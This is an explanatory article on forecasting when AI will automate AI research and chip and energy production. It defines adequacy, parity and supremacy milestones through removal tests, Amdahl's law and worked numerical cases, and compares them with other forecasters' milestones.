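# Stages of AI automation in research and production: adequacy, parity, supremacy and their forecast dates

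## What makes human labour a bottleneck in AI progress

Automating AI research means gradually transferring the work of designing, building, training and testing better AI systems from people to AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the idea to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once someone built a machine smarter than a human. The transfer is now well under way at the companies that build the most capable models. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. People there still choose most of what to work on. Forecasters disagree about how long that will last and how much faster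 AI will improve afterwards. To put dates on the process, they divide it into stages according to what humans still contribute.

### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developer trains it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs score better on some measure. Much of the research staff's work is finding changes to this process that will improve the next model, such as new data, a better algorithm or a different way of rewarding good answers.

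OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers develop a change to a model. They design the change, write evaluations to judge the resulting model, and write the infrastructure for testing the change at scale. They catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. If the change works, they integrate it into a core training run, which produces one of the company's main models. A failure at any step can delay the whole process.

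Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has drawn up a finer list. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks under six headings:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training runs, evaluations, hardware, and serving models to users.
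- Analyse: experiments, models, how they behave in use, and work from outside the company.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Research scientists and research engineers do most of this work. As Toner and colleagues describe the roles, scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and collect datasets. The roles overlap in practice.

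Seniority matters as much as job title. At Anthropic, a new employee might be asked to fix a broken export button and a more experienced one to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, while the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. AI systems have started with the junior work. In 2024, every researcher who took part in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results. But in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) already designed every experiment, though humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

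Some difficulties in AI research would face any researcher, human or machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two examples: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

### AI research and AI production

AI research needs chips and electricity, and the people who supply them do quite different jobs from researchers. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, therefore treats AI research and AI production as separate sectors. AI research is the design, building, training and testing of AI systems, including the engineering. AI production is the physical chain that makes and runs those systems: mines, chip factories, the firms that equip those factories, power plants and data centres.

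Research and production are treated separately because a machine could be very good at one and useless at the other. Nearly all AI research happens on a computer, where AI systems can already act. Mining ore or repairing an electrical transformer requires physical labour, which so far comes mostly from humans.

Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of improved hardware as part of "AI R&D", insofar as it improves AI. If a company's models wrote all its software and ran all its experiments, humans would still do a large part of the AI R&D under this definition, but might do none of the company's AI research under Cotra's. Readers can therefore compare forecasts of when "AI R&D" will be automated only if each forecast defines the term.

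### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs complements when each makes the other more valuable. A tractor, for example, multiplies what a farmer can grow but produces nothing without a driver. Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, as a tractor can replace a team of oxen. Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes, and the elasticity of substitution measures where. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, such as one driver per tractor. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one input can replace the other.

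Cotra gives the example of farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up all their machinery and work like medieval peasants, and by 100% if the people vanished and the machinery stayed. These losses add up to far more than 100%, as is normal for complements, so subtracting the machines' contribution from 100% can't show how much the humans matter.

The same holds for the share of work that AI does. A tractor supplies nearly all the pulling power on a modern farm, but that doesn't show whether the farm could run without a driver. Most published figures on AI companies are of this kind. Anthropic's 80% is a share of code. OpenAI reported a ratio of hours, with its research organisation using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI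 put the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents complete unaided at 46%, and in the same publication called humans "still central to AI development".

When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale a system up. If this small human share of the work is indispensable, removing the people would stop the research, however much the agents write. Cotra guesses that a leading company staffed only by today's agents would get stuck within weeks, but says this is not obvious.

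### Amdahl's law

How much can AI speed up research while people still do part of it? The standard starting point is a formula from computer engineering, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces to Gene Amdahl in 1967. Let *p* be the share of the work, measured by the time it used to take, that AI accelerates, and let *s* be the factor by which AI accelerates it. Then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

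If AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 9. The other 10 hours, which only people can do, don't change, so the project takes 19 hours and is 5.3 times faster overall. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so it could never be more than 10 times faster.

| Share of work AI accelerates | AI's part 10× faster | AI's part 100× faster | AI's part instant |
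|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Speeding up the automated part of the work a hundredfold instead of tenfold barely speeds up the whole if humans still do half the work, but makes it about five times faster if they do only 1%. Making AI more versatile is therefore a different kind of progress from making it faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, uses a separate variable for each, with "capability" as the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all and "efficiency" as how much it gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks.

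The remaining human work also becomes more important as the rest of the work speeds up. In the 100-hour project, the 10 hours of human work grew from a tenth of the total time to more than half. Anthropic has experienced this: once Claude was producing much more code, human review of the code became a new bottleneck.

The removal test can also be applied to this example. Removing the AI returns the project to 100 hours, which lowers the pace by 81%. If the people are removed instead, the project never finishes, so the pace drops by 100%, even though AI was doing nine-tenths of the original work.

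One simplification in Amdahl's formula is that it treats the work as a single queue in which each step waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, uses the formula to show that if writing candidate designs takes a fifth of the total time, a tool that writes them 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by only 1.235 times. The paper cautions that real workflows are not serial, and that how long they take depends on which tasks hold up others, competition for shared resources and when people are free.

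The formula also holds the mix of work constant, but people tend to do more of a task when a new tool makes it faster. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considers a researcher who spends half the day coding and needs a fixed amount of code for each idea. If coding became instant, the researcher would have twice as many hours for everything else, and so would produce at most twice as many ideas and twice as much code. But Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so their mix of work cannot have stayed constant.

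Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since AI may write wordier code. Halving it would still leave a factor of four, well above Kwa's limit of two. A more serious doubt, which Kwa also raises, is that much of the new code may be barely useful, and nobody would have bothered to write it by hand. In that case the extra code shows that coding became easier, but it is weak evidence about research. Kwa presents the modelling as a personal view that others at METR disagree with.

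### Uplift, time horizon, effective compute and research taste

Four terms recur in the forecasts.

**Uplift** is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. Any uplift figure should specify the kind of work, because the factor can vary widely even within one company in one quarter. Kwa derives an uplift of about 2.8 for a researcher's total output from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, assuming that coding was half the job and AI helped with nothing else. The figure for the company's overall technical progress is about 1.8, because progress depends on computing power as well as labour.

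**Time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's best-known version uses 50%. Anthropic cites horizons on software tasks of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not that the model itself works for that long. Epoch AI points out that the underlying tests leave out much of what research involves, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

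**Effective compute** is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. Forecasters like it because it puts hardware and software progress on one scale.

**Research taste** is skill at choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve effort. Anthropic's examples are choosing important problems, telling reliable results from doubtful ones and recognising when to abandon an approach. Epoch AI's example is deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. Anthropic thinks humans have an advantage in taste for now. How long they keep it directly affects when AI can automate the last few per cent of the work in Amdahl's formula.

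### Why forecasters want finer milestones than "AGI"

For years, forecasters usually tried to predict when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra described a dispute over whether it had already arrived. The commentator Dean Ball had claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra and many others who worry about extreme risks from AI disagreed. A forecast of AGI's date is hard to use when informed people can look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

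Vague definitions of "powerful AI" did less harm when it seemed far off. Suppose a strict definition is met three years later than a loose one. Switching from the loose definition to the strict one would lengthen a thirty-year forecast by a tenth, but would turn a two-year forecast into a five-year one. According to Cotra, when timelines are only a few years long, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, which is the time within which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to happen.

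Cotra's earlier milestone defined "full automation" of AI R&D as the point where firing all the technical staff of the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra admits was "pretty arbitrary". The newer scheme also imagines removing the humans, but it defines three milestones, adequacy, parity and supremacy, separately for AI research and AI production.

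## Adequacy, parity and supremacy defined

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would cut its output by 100%, as it would have at any time in the past. By this measure, all the farm machinery invented since the year 1000 has made no difference to farming.

A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can first produce something without humans running them. Output would still collapse if the humans left, but any rate above zero counts.

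Parity is the first point at which removing all the AI systems from a sector would slow it more than removing all the humans. Cotra expects people to remain better than AI at many important subtasks at that point, so losing them would also slow the sector a great deal.

Supremacy is the first point at which removing the humans would raise productivity. Cotra's example is chess. A human can draw against a chess program by playing whatever moves another program recommends, but someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would leave the human out. In a sector that has reached supremacy, people are no longer worth the overhead of dealing with them or the cost of their food.

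These definitions would work for any sector, such as agriculture or finance. Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and AI production, giving six milestones, because she expects those two sectors to set the pace for the rest. The earliest milestone is probably AI research adequacy, which in April 2026 she thought was very close and might even have passed. The most demanding is AI production supremacy. Making chips and electricity takes such a wide range of physical skills that, according to Planned Obsolescence, machines that reached this milestone would do better without human help at practically any physical goal with a checkable result, from mining ore to terraforming a planet.

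### The definitions as formulas

Let Y(H, A) be the rate at which a sector produces with its human workforce H and its AI systems A. The rate would be Y(0, A) without the humans and Y(H, 0) without the AI systems. In a chip factory, the rate might be chips per month. In AI research, it is the pace of technical progress, which has no agreed unit.

- Adequacy: Y(0, A) > 0
- Parity: Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0)
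- Supremacy: Y(0, A) > Y(H, A)

The formula for parity follows from Cotra's wording. Removing the AI systems lowers the sector's output by Y(H, A) − Y(H, 0), and removing the humans lowers it by Y(H, A) − Y(0, A). Y(H, A) cancels when the two losses are compared, so the first loss is larger if and only if Y(0, A) is greater than Y(H, 0). Parity therefore depends on how much AI working alone would produce compared with humans working alone.

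Two ratios connect the formulas to forecasters' published figures. Let *r* be the share of its pace that a sector keeps without humans, Y(0, A)/Y(H, A). Let *u* be the uplift AI gives to the sector's overall output, Y(H, A)/Y(H, 0). Adequacy is then *r* > 0, parity is *r* > 1/*u* and supremacy is *r* > 1.

If AI doubles a sector's output, it reaches parity there when it can sustain more than half the current pace without people. If AI multiplies output by ten, a tenth of the current pace is enough. A sector can therefore reach parity because AI has become a better assistant, even if the share of the current pace that AI can sustain alone has not grown. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took AI to be roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic in November, which would mean that parity there requires AI to sustain about half the present pace alone.

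### The order of the milestones

Parity implies adequacy. The output of humans working alone, Y(H, 0), can't be negative, so any output greater than it must be greater than zero.

Supremacy implies parity if AI does not make humans less productive, that is, if Y(H, A) ≥ Y(H, 0). Under supremacy, Y(0, A) is greater than Y(H, A), so it is also greater than Y(H, 0).

Without the proviso, a firm could meet the condition for supremacy but not the one for parity. For example, a firm's workers might produce 110 units on their own but only 100 with AI, because they spend so much time repairing its mistakes. If the AI systems alone would produce 105, removing the humans raises output from 100 to 105, which meets the condition for supremacy. The firm doesn't meet the condition for parity, because the humans alone would produce more than the AI alone. It would do best to stop using AI, and would stay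 in this position only while its managers misjudged the AI's effect on output.

Each milestone is the first moment at which its condition holds, so the implications mean that adequacy can't come after parity and, given the proviso, parity can't come after supremacy. Milestones could coincide, because a single new model could take a sector from below adequacy straight to parity. Cotra expects parity in AI research to come a couple of years after adequacy, but that is a forecast about technology, and the definitions allow a gap of any length.

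The definitions also allow either research or production to be automated first. Robots could in principle run a crude chip supply chain before AI systems could do any research unaided. Cotra expects research to come first because she thinks automated research would produce AI that learns physical skills from far less data.

### Six invented cases

In each row of this table, humans and AI together produce 100 units. The last column applies Cotra's earlier test for "full automation", which a company passes if losing its human staff would slow it by less than 25%.

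| Output without humans | Output without AI | Loss from removing humans | Loss from removing AI | Milestones reached | 25% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 40 | None | Fails |
| 5 | 50 | 95 | 50 | Adequacy | Fails |
| 40 | 30 | 60 | 70 | Adequacy, parity | Fails |
| 80 | 15 | 20 | 85 | Adequacy, parity | Passes |
| 103 | 15 | −3 (a gain) | 85 | All three | Passes |
| 80 | 85 | 20 | 15 | Adequacy | Passes |

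If AI alone produces 0 units and humans alone produce 60, AI is only a useful tool. A modern farm is a more extreme example, and it shows that even a tenfold uplift is not evidence of adequacy.

At 5 and 50, AI has doubled the sector's output, but on its own it would take twenty years to make the progress the sector now makes in one. This is close to the scenario in which Cotra thinks adequacy might already exist, with tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code and advancing AI research a little after several years.

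The sector with 40 and 30 has reached parity, yet it would lose 60% of its output if it dismissed its people. A company in this position would have a strong reason to keep its researchers. Parity describes which kind of labour matters more in total, and it doesn't imply that anyone is about to lose their job.

Output without AI is 30 in one row and 15 in the next two, but the people in those rows needn't be any less capable. Joint output is always set to 100, so the same human output appears half as large once the total has doubled. A real company would probably reach parity this way, with its researchers working as before while the AI systems contribute more.

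### The 25% test and parity

The 25% test is Y(0, A) > 0.75 × Y(H, A), or *r* > 0.75. Cotra first proposed it in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 and described what work might feel like at that stage. Human researchers would set broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, such as finding training algorithms that learn from less data. Teams of thousands of agents would then run dozens of experiments across hundreds of chips. People would still choose the direction, but their choices would account for less than a quarter of the pace.

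In April, Cotra described AI systems that pass this test as "somewhat better than parity". This description fits the case of 80 and 15, which passes the test, and the case of 40 and 30, which has reached parity but is well short of passing. It doesn't fit the case of 80 and 85. That sector passes because losing the humans causes a drop of only 20%, but losing the AI causes a drop of 15%, so the humans still matter more than the AI.

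The exception arises because the 25% test doesn't measure what humans could produce without AI. Adding the condition that AI has sped up the sector as a whole by at least a third (*u* is at least 4/3) removes the exception. Humans alone then produce at most 75 units out of 100. A sector that passes the test gets more than 75 from AI alone, so it must have reached parity.

A case like 80 and 85 could occur where a shortage of something else makes both human and AI labour matter little. Suppose human and AI labour are interchangeable, with humans supplying 55% of the total and AI 45%, and that the firm has so few chips for experiments that progress grows only with the fourth root of labour. The firm would keep 0.45^(1/4), or 82%, of its pace without humans and 0.55^(1/4), or 86%, without AI. It passes the 25% test mainly because it has too few chips to make full use of its researchers.

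Cotra's remark is reasonable for AI research, although it is not true by definition. In the calculation she published in November, labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. If human and AI labour are interchangeable, AI must supply more than 56% of the total to sustain three-quarters of the pace on its own. The humans, supplying less than 44%, could sustain at most 66% of the pace on their own, so the firm has reached parity. An overall uplift of two, which is roughly what Cotra inferred for Anthropic, is well above the required 4/3.

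Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, uses a different threshold for full automation in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*: a slowdown of about 5%, which means *r* is about 0.95. It gives a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and perhaps a 26% chance of full automation by then. These figures could plausibly be so close if AI systems would improve quickly after reaching parity, because using a 5% threshold instead of 25% would then change the date very little.

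### Who and what to remove

The formulas look exact, but Y(0, A) and Y(H, 0) describe situations that nobody has seen, and forecasters can imagine them differently.

The definitions differ in which humans they remove. In Cotra's January test, the leading company fires all its "members of technical staff", a job title that covers researchers and engineers. In the April version, every human in the world is magically prevented from doing AI research or engineering. Redwood Research's definition removes everyone who knows how to program or has done machine-learning research. A chief executive who used to train neural networks could keep steering the company under the January test but not under Redwood Research's definition. This difference could decide whether the company passes if humans' most valuable contribution is a few decisions about what to pursue.

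It is even less clear what removing the AI would mean. AI researchers study AI models, so a company with no models would have nothing to research. A sensible reading removes AI as a worker but keeps the models as objects of study. Ordinary software has contained some machine learning for many years, so it is also unclear whether those older tools would be removed. Redwood Research handles this by asking which would do more harm, firing all the humans or going back to the AI of 2020. A domain has reached parity when firing the humans would do less harm. The AI of 2020 was of little help with research, so this version should give nearly the same date as Cotra's, and forecasters do not have to decide whether a spam filter counts as AI.

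### How long to wait, and what may change

An AI company might seem to run normally just after its humans leave, because training runs they had started would continue and agents would work through tasks already assigned to them. Cotra guessed in April that agents would get stuck within weeks. If so, output would be above zero in the first few days but zero in the third month, and measuring only the first few days would attribute to the AI work that depended on plans humans had left behind.

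A very long adaptation period can make the original AI systems look more capable than they were. Agents that start at 5% of the old pace might train better agents, which would work faster and train better ones again. After enough years the sector might pass the 25% test, even though the original systems were barely adequate. To describe those systems, Y(0, A) has to hold their abilities fixed. Redwood Research does this for its milestone covering industry and war by allowing a brief adaptation period in which AI makes no further progress.

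Slow progress is also hard to see. A company moving at 5% of its former pace makes about 18 days' worth of progress in a year, which an observer could easily mistake for none. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that scientific progress can be measured only in retrospect, whereas gains in individual productivity are obvious at once. If he is right, a burst of activity in an unstaffed laboratory would be weak evidence of progress until observers could see whether anything useful came of it.

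Some adaptation seems fair, because a company designed around people could fail without them for trivial reasons. For example, an agent might wait forever for a manager to approve a purchase. That wouldn't show that AI can't do research, since changing one setting beforehand would have solved the problem. Cotra allows for some adaptation when she imagines replacing the researchers with "giant teams of AI agents", rather than just leaving the existing agents to cope. To keep the comparison even, a company that loses its AI should also have time to rearrange its work.

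How much adaptation to allow depends on whether the milestone concerns what AI could do or what companies have set it up to do. Cotra addressed this question in Planned Obsolescence when she defined self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. If AI could run power plants through robots, but people still did that work and few robots existed, the AI would not necessarily count as self-sufficient. Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage because she expects AI companies and chip factories to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. The distinction matters less in AI research, where new agents need computer access rather than robots.

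### Whether the savings buy more chips

Under supremacy, removing the humans raises output. This can happen only if the humans use up something valuable, such as the time that AI systems spend explaining their work or the money that pays salaries. Otherwise the AI systems could ignore them, and humans and AI together would never produce less than AI alone.

Suppose a company's AI systems would produce 100 units with its people and 98 without them. The people still add to output, so the company falls just short of supremacy. Now suppose the company can spend their salaries on computing power, which gives it 10% more. If output grows with the square root of computing power, output without people rises from 98 to 98 × √1.1, or about 103 units. The company then reaches supremacy with the same AI, because the rules allow it to redirect the salaries.

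Cotra evidently means to count the savings, since her chess example is about games won per dollar and she mentions the cost of food. The same rule should then apply to parity. A company that gives up its AI systems could spend what it saves on hiring more people or giving its researchers more chips for experiments. The savings matter much less for adequacy, because agents that get stuck when they can't tell a good result from a bad one would probably get stuck on a larger cluster too.

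### Help from outside the sector

If only one company loses its researchers, its agents can still copy methods from papers by people elsewhere, and they might keep up a respectable pace as followers. In Cotra's April version, every human in the world stops doing AI research at once, so the agents have to supply all the new ideas themselves. This makes it a harder test than her January version.

However, people in other sectors still work, including those who build the data centres and keep the power on. AI systems could therefore reach research adequacy, or even research supremacy, while depending on humans for all their chips.

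Agents that repeated last year's training recipe on a bigger cluster of new chips would raise effective compute and get a better model without discovering anything. Cotra's January test would count this as progress because it measures progress on benchmarks. A forecaster interested in research should count only improvements in method.

Outside help can also be a matter of degree. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra suggested weaker versions of self-sufficiency that forecasters could use. They could ask how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AI systems, and whether those people need their own expertise or can just follow the AI's directions. She expects at least one of these weaker milestones to be more directly useful for policy.

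The same approach would help with AI research. A laboratory's last human employee might be someone who replaces faulty cables when an AI agent asks. If that job counts as AI research, the laboratory may fall short of adequacy because it still needs a person for manual work, but if the job counts as AI production, the laboratory could have reached research supremacy. Cotra's definitions put data centres in AI production, which favours counting the job there too.

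### A company that has forgotten how to work without AI

Suppose a company's researchers and AI systems together produce 100 units, and that the researchers could produce 45 alone and the AI systems 40. For the next few years the researchers write no code and only supervise agents, and their output without AI would fall to 30 units. If everything else is unchanged, the company has reached parity even though its AI systems have not improved.

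By the formula, a company whose staff forget how to work without AI reaches parity sooner. This is partly reasonable, because parity concerns how much a sector depends on its AI, and a company with rusty programmers depends on it more. But it makes parity a misleading measure of how capable AI has become. The loss of skill would also be partly temporary, because people can relearn, so the result again depends on how long after removing the AI one measures output.

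One way to avoid this problem is to compare the AI with people who have not lost their skills. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) do this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with a milestone they call the Superhuman AI Researcher. Roughly, a company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Few companies could assemble such a team, so this standard is usually stricter than parity, but a company can't meet it by letting its own staff lose their skills.

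Forgetting does not directly affect adequacy, because the definition of adequacy does not include Y(H, 0). But it could make supremacy arrive sooner, because supervisors who no longer understand the code may miss errors they would once have caught. As their contribution to the joint output shrinks, the company loses less by removing them.

### Why adequacy may pass unseen

Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI systems when they first became barely adequate at it. In the hypothetical case of 5 and 50, a company would have to give up 95% of its progress to find out whether the systems were adequate. It would also have to wait long enough to tell very slow progress from none, while its competitors continued at full speed.

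As AI improves, the company loses less output by removing the humans. It loses 95 units in that case, 60 when AI alone produces 40 and humans alone produce 30, and 20 when those figures are 80 and 15. The company gains only at supremacy. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to discover supremacy by trying it, perhaps by letting a few people go at a time. They have no such reason to discover adequacy. Parity is even harder to test directly, because the company would have to remove the humans and the AI in separate trials and lose substantial output in both.

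What AI adds is easier to estimate. Every AI company once worked without useful AI assistance, so researchers can compare its present pace with its past one, or ask people to do some tasks with AI and others without. Even these estimates are getting harder to make. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how its trials on software developers were complicated by developers' expectations that AI would speed up their work. Many developers also now have agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. Researchers have no past to compare with for Y(0, A), because no AI company has ever operated without people.

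Researchers test AI on individual tasks instead. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards that the organisation applies to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Like any share of work, this figure doesn't show how much Epoch AI would still produce if its staff left, because the missing third might include something indispensable.

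Narayanan thinks humans would still be indispensable even if the scores reached 100%. According to Narayanan, AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving humans the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. If nothing gets done without this work, AI could perform every task on a company's list and the company would still fall short of adequacy. But AI may be able to do this work badly, which would be enough for adequacy. The argument is a better reason to doubt that AI will soon pass the 25% test, where doing this work badly could cause serious harm, than to doubt that it will soon reach adequacy.

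Agents already have some of the abilities that the in-between work requires. They can run for a long time, start and instruct other agents, and leave notes for one another. Cotra thought in April that these abilities might be all that the work requires.

She expects similar uncertainty about self-sufficient AI. Planned Obsolescence describes a likely period in which AI systems do most of the research and development and there are many robots, but humans still do a few jobs. Nobody will be sure how replaceable those last people are. An AI company could likewise find it hard to tell, while its last few researchers still work there, whether losing them would slow it by 5% or stop it altogether.

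## How other milestones and company thresholds compare

Nobody can remove the people from an AI company to see what happens, so most forecasters and companies instead compare AI with human experts, count the tasks it can do, describe how closely people supervise it, or measure how fast it is improving. Some also track which decisions a company lets AI make. These measures can give very different results for the same company in the same month. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold for automated research in its safety policy, although people there still set the research direction.

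As before, *r* is a sector's pace without humans divided by its pace with them, and it is above 0 at adequacy and above 1 at supremacy.

### Automated Coder

The milestone most similar to parity is Automated Coder, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding systems. This is Cotra's parity test applied only to coding, with output measured in working software instead of research progress.

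The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a stronger wording, in which an Automated Coder can do all the coding for an AI project and replace its entire coding staff. How much stronger this is depends on what "replace" means. Suppose a company's engineers and AI systems write 100 units of software a month together, but the AI alone would write 60 and the engineers alone would write 20. The AI could replace the engineers as they were before they had AI, because 60 is more than 20. It couldn't make up for losing them today, because the company's output would fall from 100 units to 60. The removal test compares 60 with 20, so this company passes it.

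A company could have an Automated Coder and still fall short of adequacy in AI research. Its agents could program any experiment, but if only people could choose the experiments and interpret the results, research would stop if those people left. The AI Futures Project's model also has separate stages for automating coding and automating research taste. If AI already has good research taste when it takes over coding, research parity could follow coding parity quickly.

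### Comparisons with human experts

Other milestones set a standard of human skill for AI to match or beat. One is the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, defined it by these conditions:

- With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
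- On average, each agent completes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- The agents can do such tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise.

A company with 1,000 research engineers would therefore need 30,000 agents, each able to finish in 16 minutes a task that takes the best engineer eight hours. Together they could do as much coding as 900,000 copies of that engineer. Speed is measured by finished work, so an agent that wrote code 30 times faster but had to redo most of it would not qualify.

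Coding parity requires far less. Agents slower than people could reach it if there were enough of them, even if they used more than 5% of the company's computing power. Running many agents is no longer the hard part. Anthropic had about 30,000 at work at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

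Two people who agree about how well AI will code could still give dates a year apart because of the conditions on cost and speed. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an AI that could do the company's coding at human cost and speed, and estimated how much longer it would take to make that AI cheap and fast enough to meet those conditions. At the 2024 rate of progress, their median estimates were 6.9 and 6 months, respectively. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 13.5 months.

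Lifland and Jurkovic also described a series of easier milestones. The first requires an AI to complete month-long software projects with an 80% success rate. These projects change up to 10,000 lines of code and come with clear instructions and tests that check the result. The next milestone involves much larger codebases, and the one after that removes the tests and gives only a vague description of the goal. In later milestones, the AI runs several connected projects at once and works on the projects that AI companies actually pursue. The milestone that removes the tests and clear instructions is the most relevant to adequacy, since an unstaffed laboratory would have nobody to write them.

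Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require it to be good at choosing experiments, though they expected the first one to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company. If they were right, AI would probably have reached research adequacy by then, because adequacy requires only some progress. The definition guarantees only that AI has passed parity in coding.

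#### Superhuman researchers

The Superhuman AI Researcher adds the missing skill, research taste. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project describes an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and can fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete. If they really are obsolete, removing them does no harm to research, so *r* is about 1 and the company is on the edge of supremacy.

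The newer version, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used in November 2026, is easier to meet because the AI only has to outperform a team of top researchers working without AI. If the AI would produce 40 units alone, the human team 35, and a company using both 100, the AI meets the newer standard even though the company would lose 60% of its output without its researchers. The same name can therefore refer to a system just past parity or to one close to supremacy.

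The AI Futures Project has a further milestone, the Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. How good such a system would be depends on whether a lead is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the best researcher learns four times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. If a lead is a difference, the best researcher leads by 3, and the AI would have to learn 4 + 6 = 10 times as much as the median researcher. If a lead is a ratio, the best researcher leads by a factor of four. Doubling that lead means multiplying by four twice, so the AI would have to learn 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much.

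#### Top experts in every field

Top-Expert-Dominating AI can match or beat the leading human specialists at almost any cognitive task, in law and medicine as well as AI research. The AI Futures Project defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, across virtually all cognitive tasks. The project says its model translates skill at AI research into these general abilities only very roughly.

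An AI that matched top experts at everything AI researchers do would almost certainly take research past parity. Whether it would also bring supremacy depends on cost. If running the AI cost far more than paying the experts it matched, a company could still gain by employing people.

AI production differs because it also involves physical work, which "cognitive tasks" excludes. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI might know more about chip manufacturing than any engineer and still depend on people to install a machine or repair a pump. Production could fall short of adequacy for as long as there were too few robots. Conversely, AI research could reach supremacy with systems that were poor at law, if the research didn't require legal skill.

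### Shares of tasks

Economic models of automation often track the share of tasks that AI can do. Tom Davidson built one of the most detailed, the Full Takeoff Model, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. As the AI Futures Project describes it, the model splits software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates the increase in effective compute needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them.

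Davidson's main measure of speed covered the whole economy. It was the time from AI that could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could readily do 100%. In 2023, Davidson gave these probabilities, on the assumption that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | AI R&D tasks only |
|---|---|---|
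| Under 3 months | about 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

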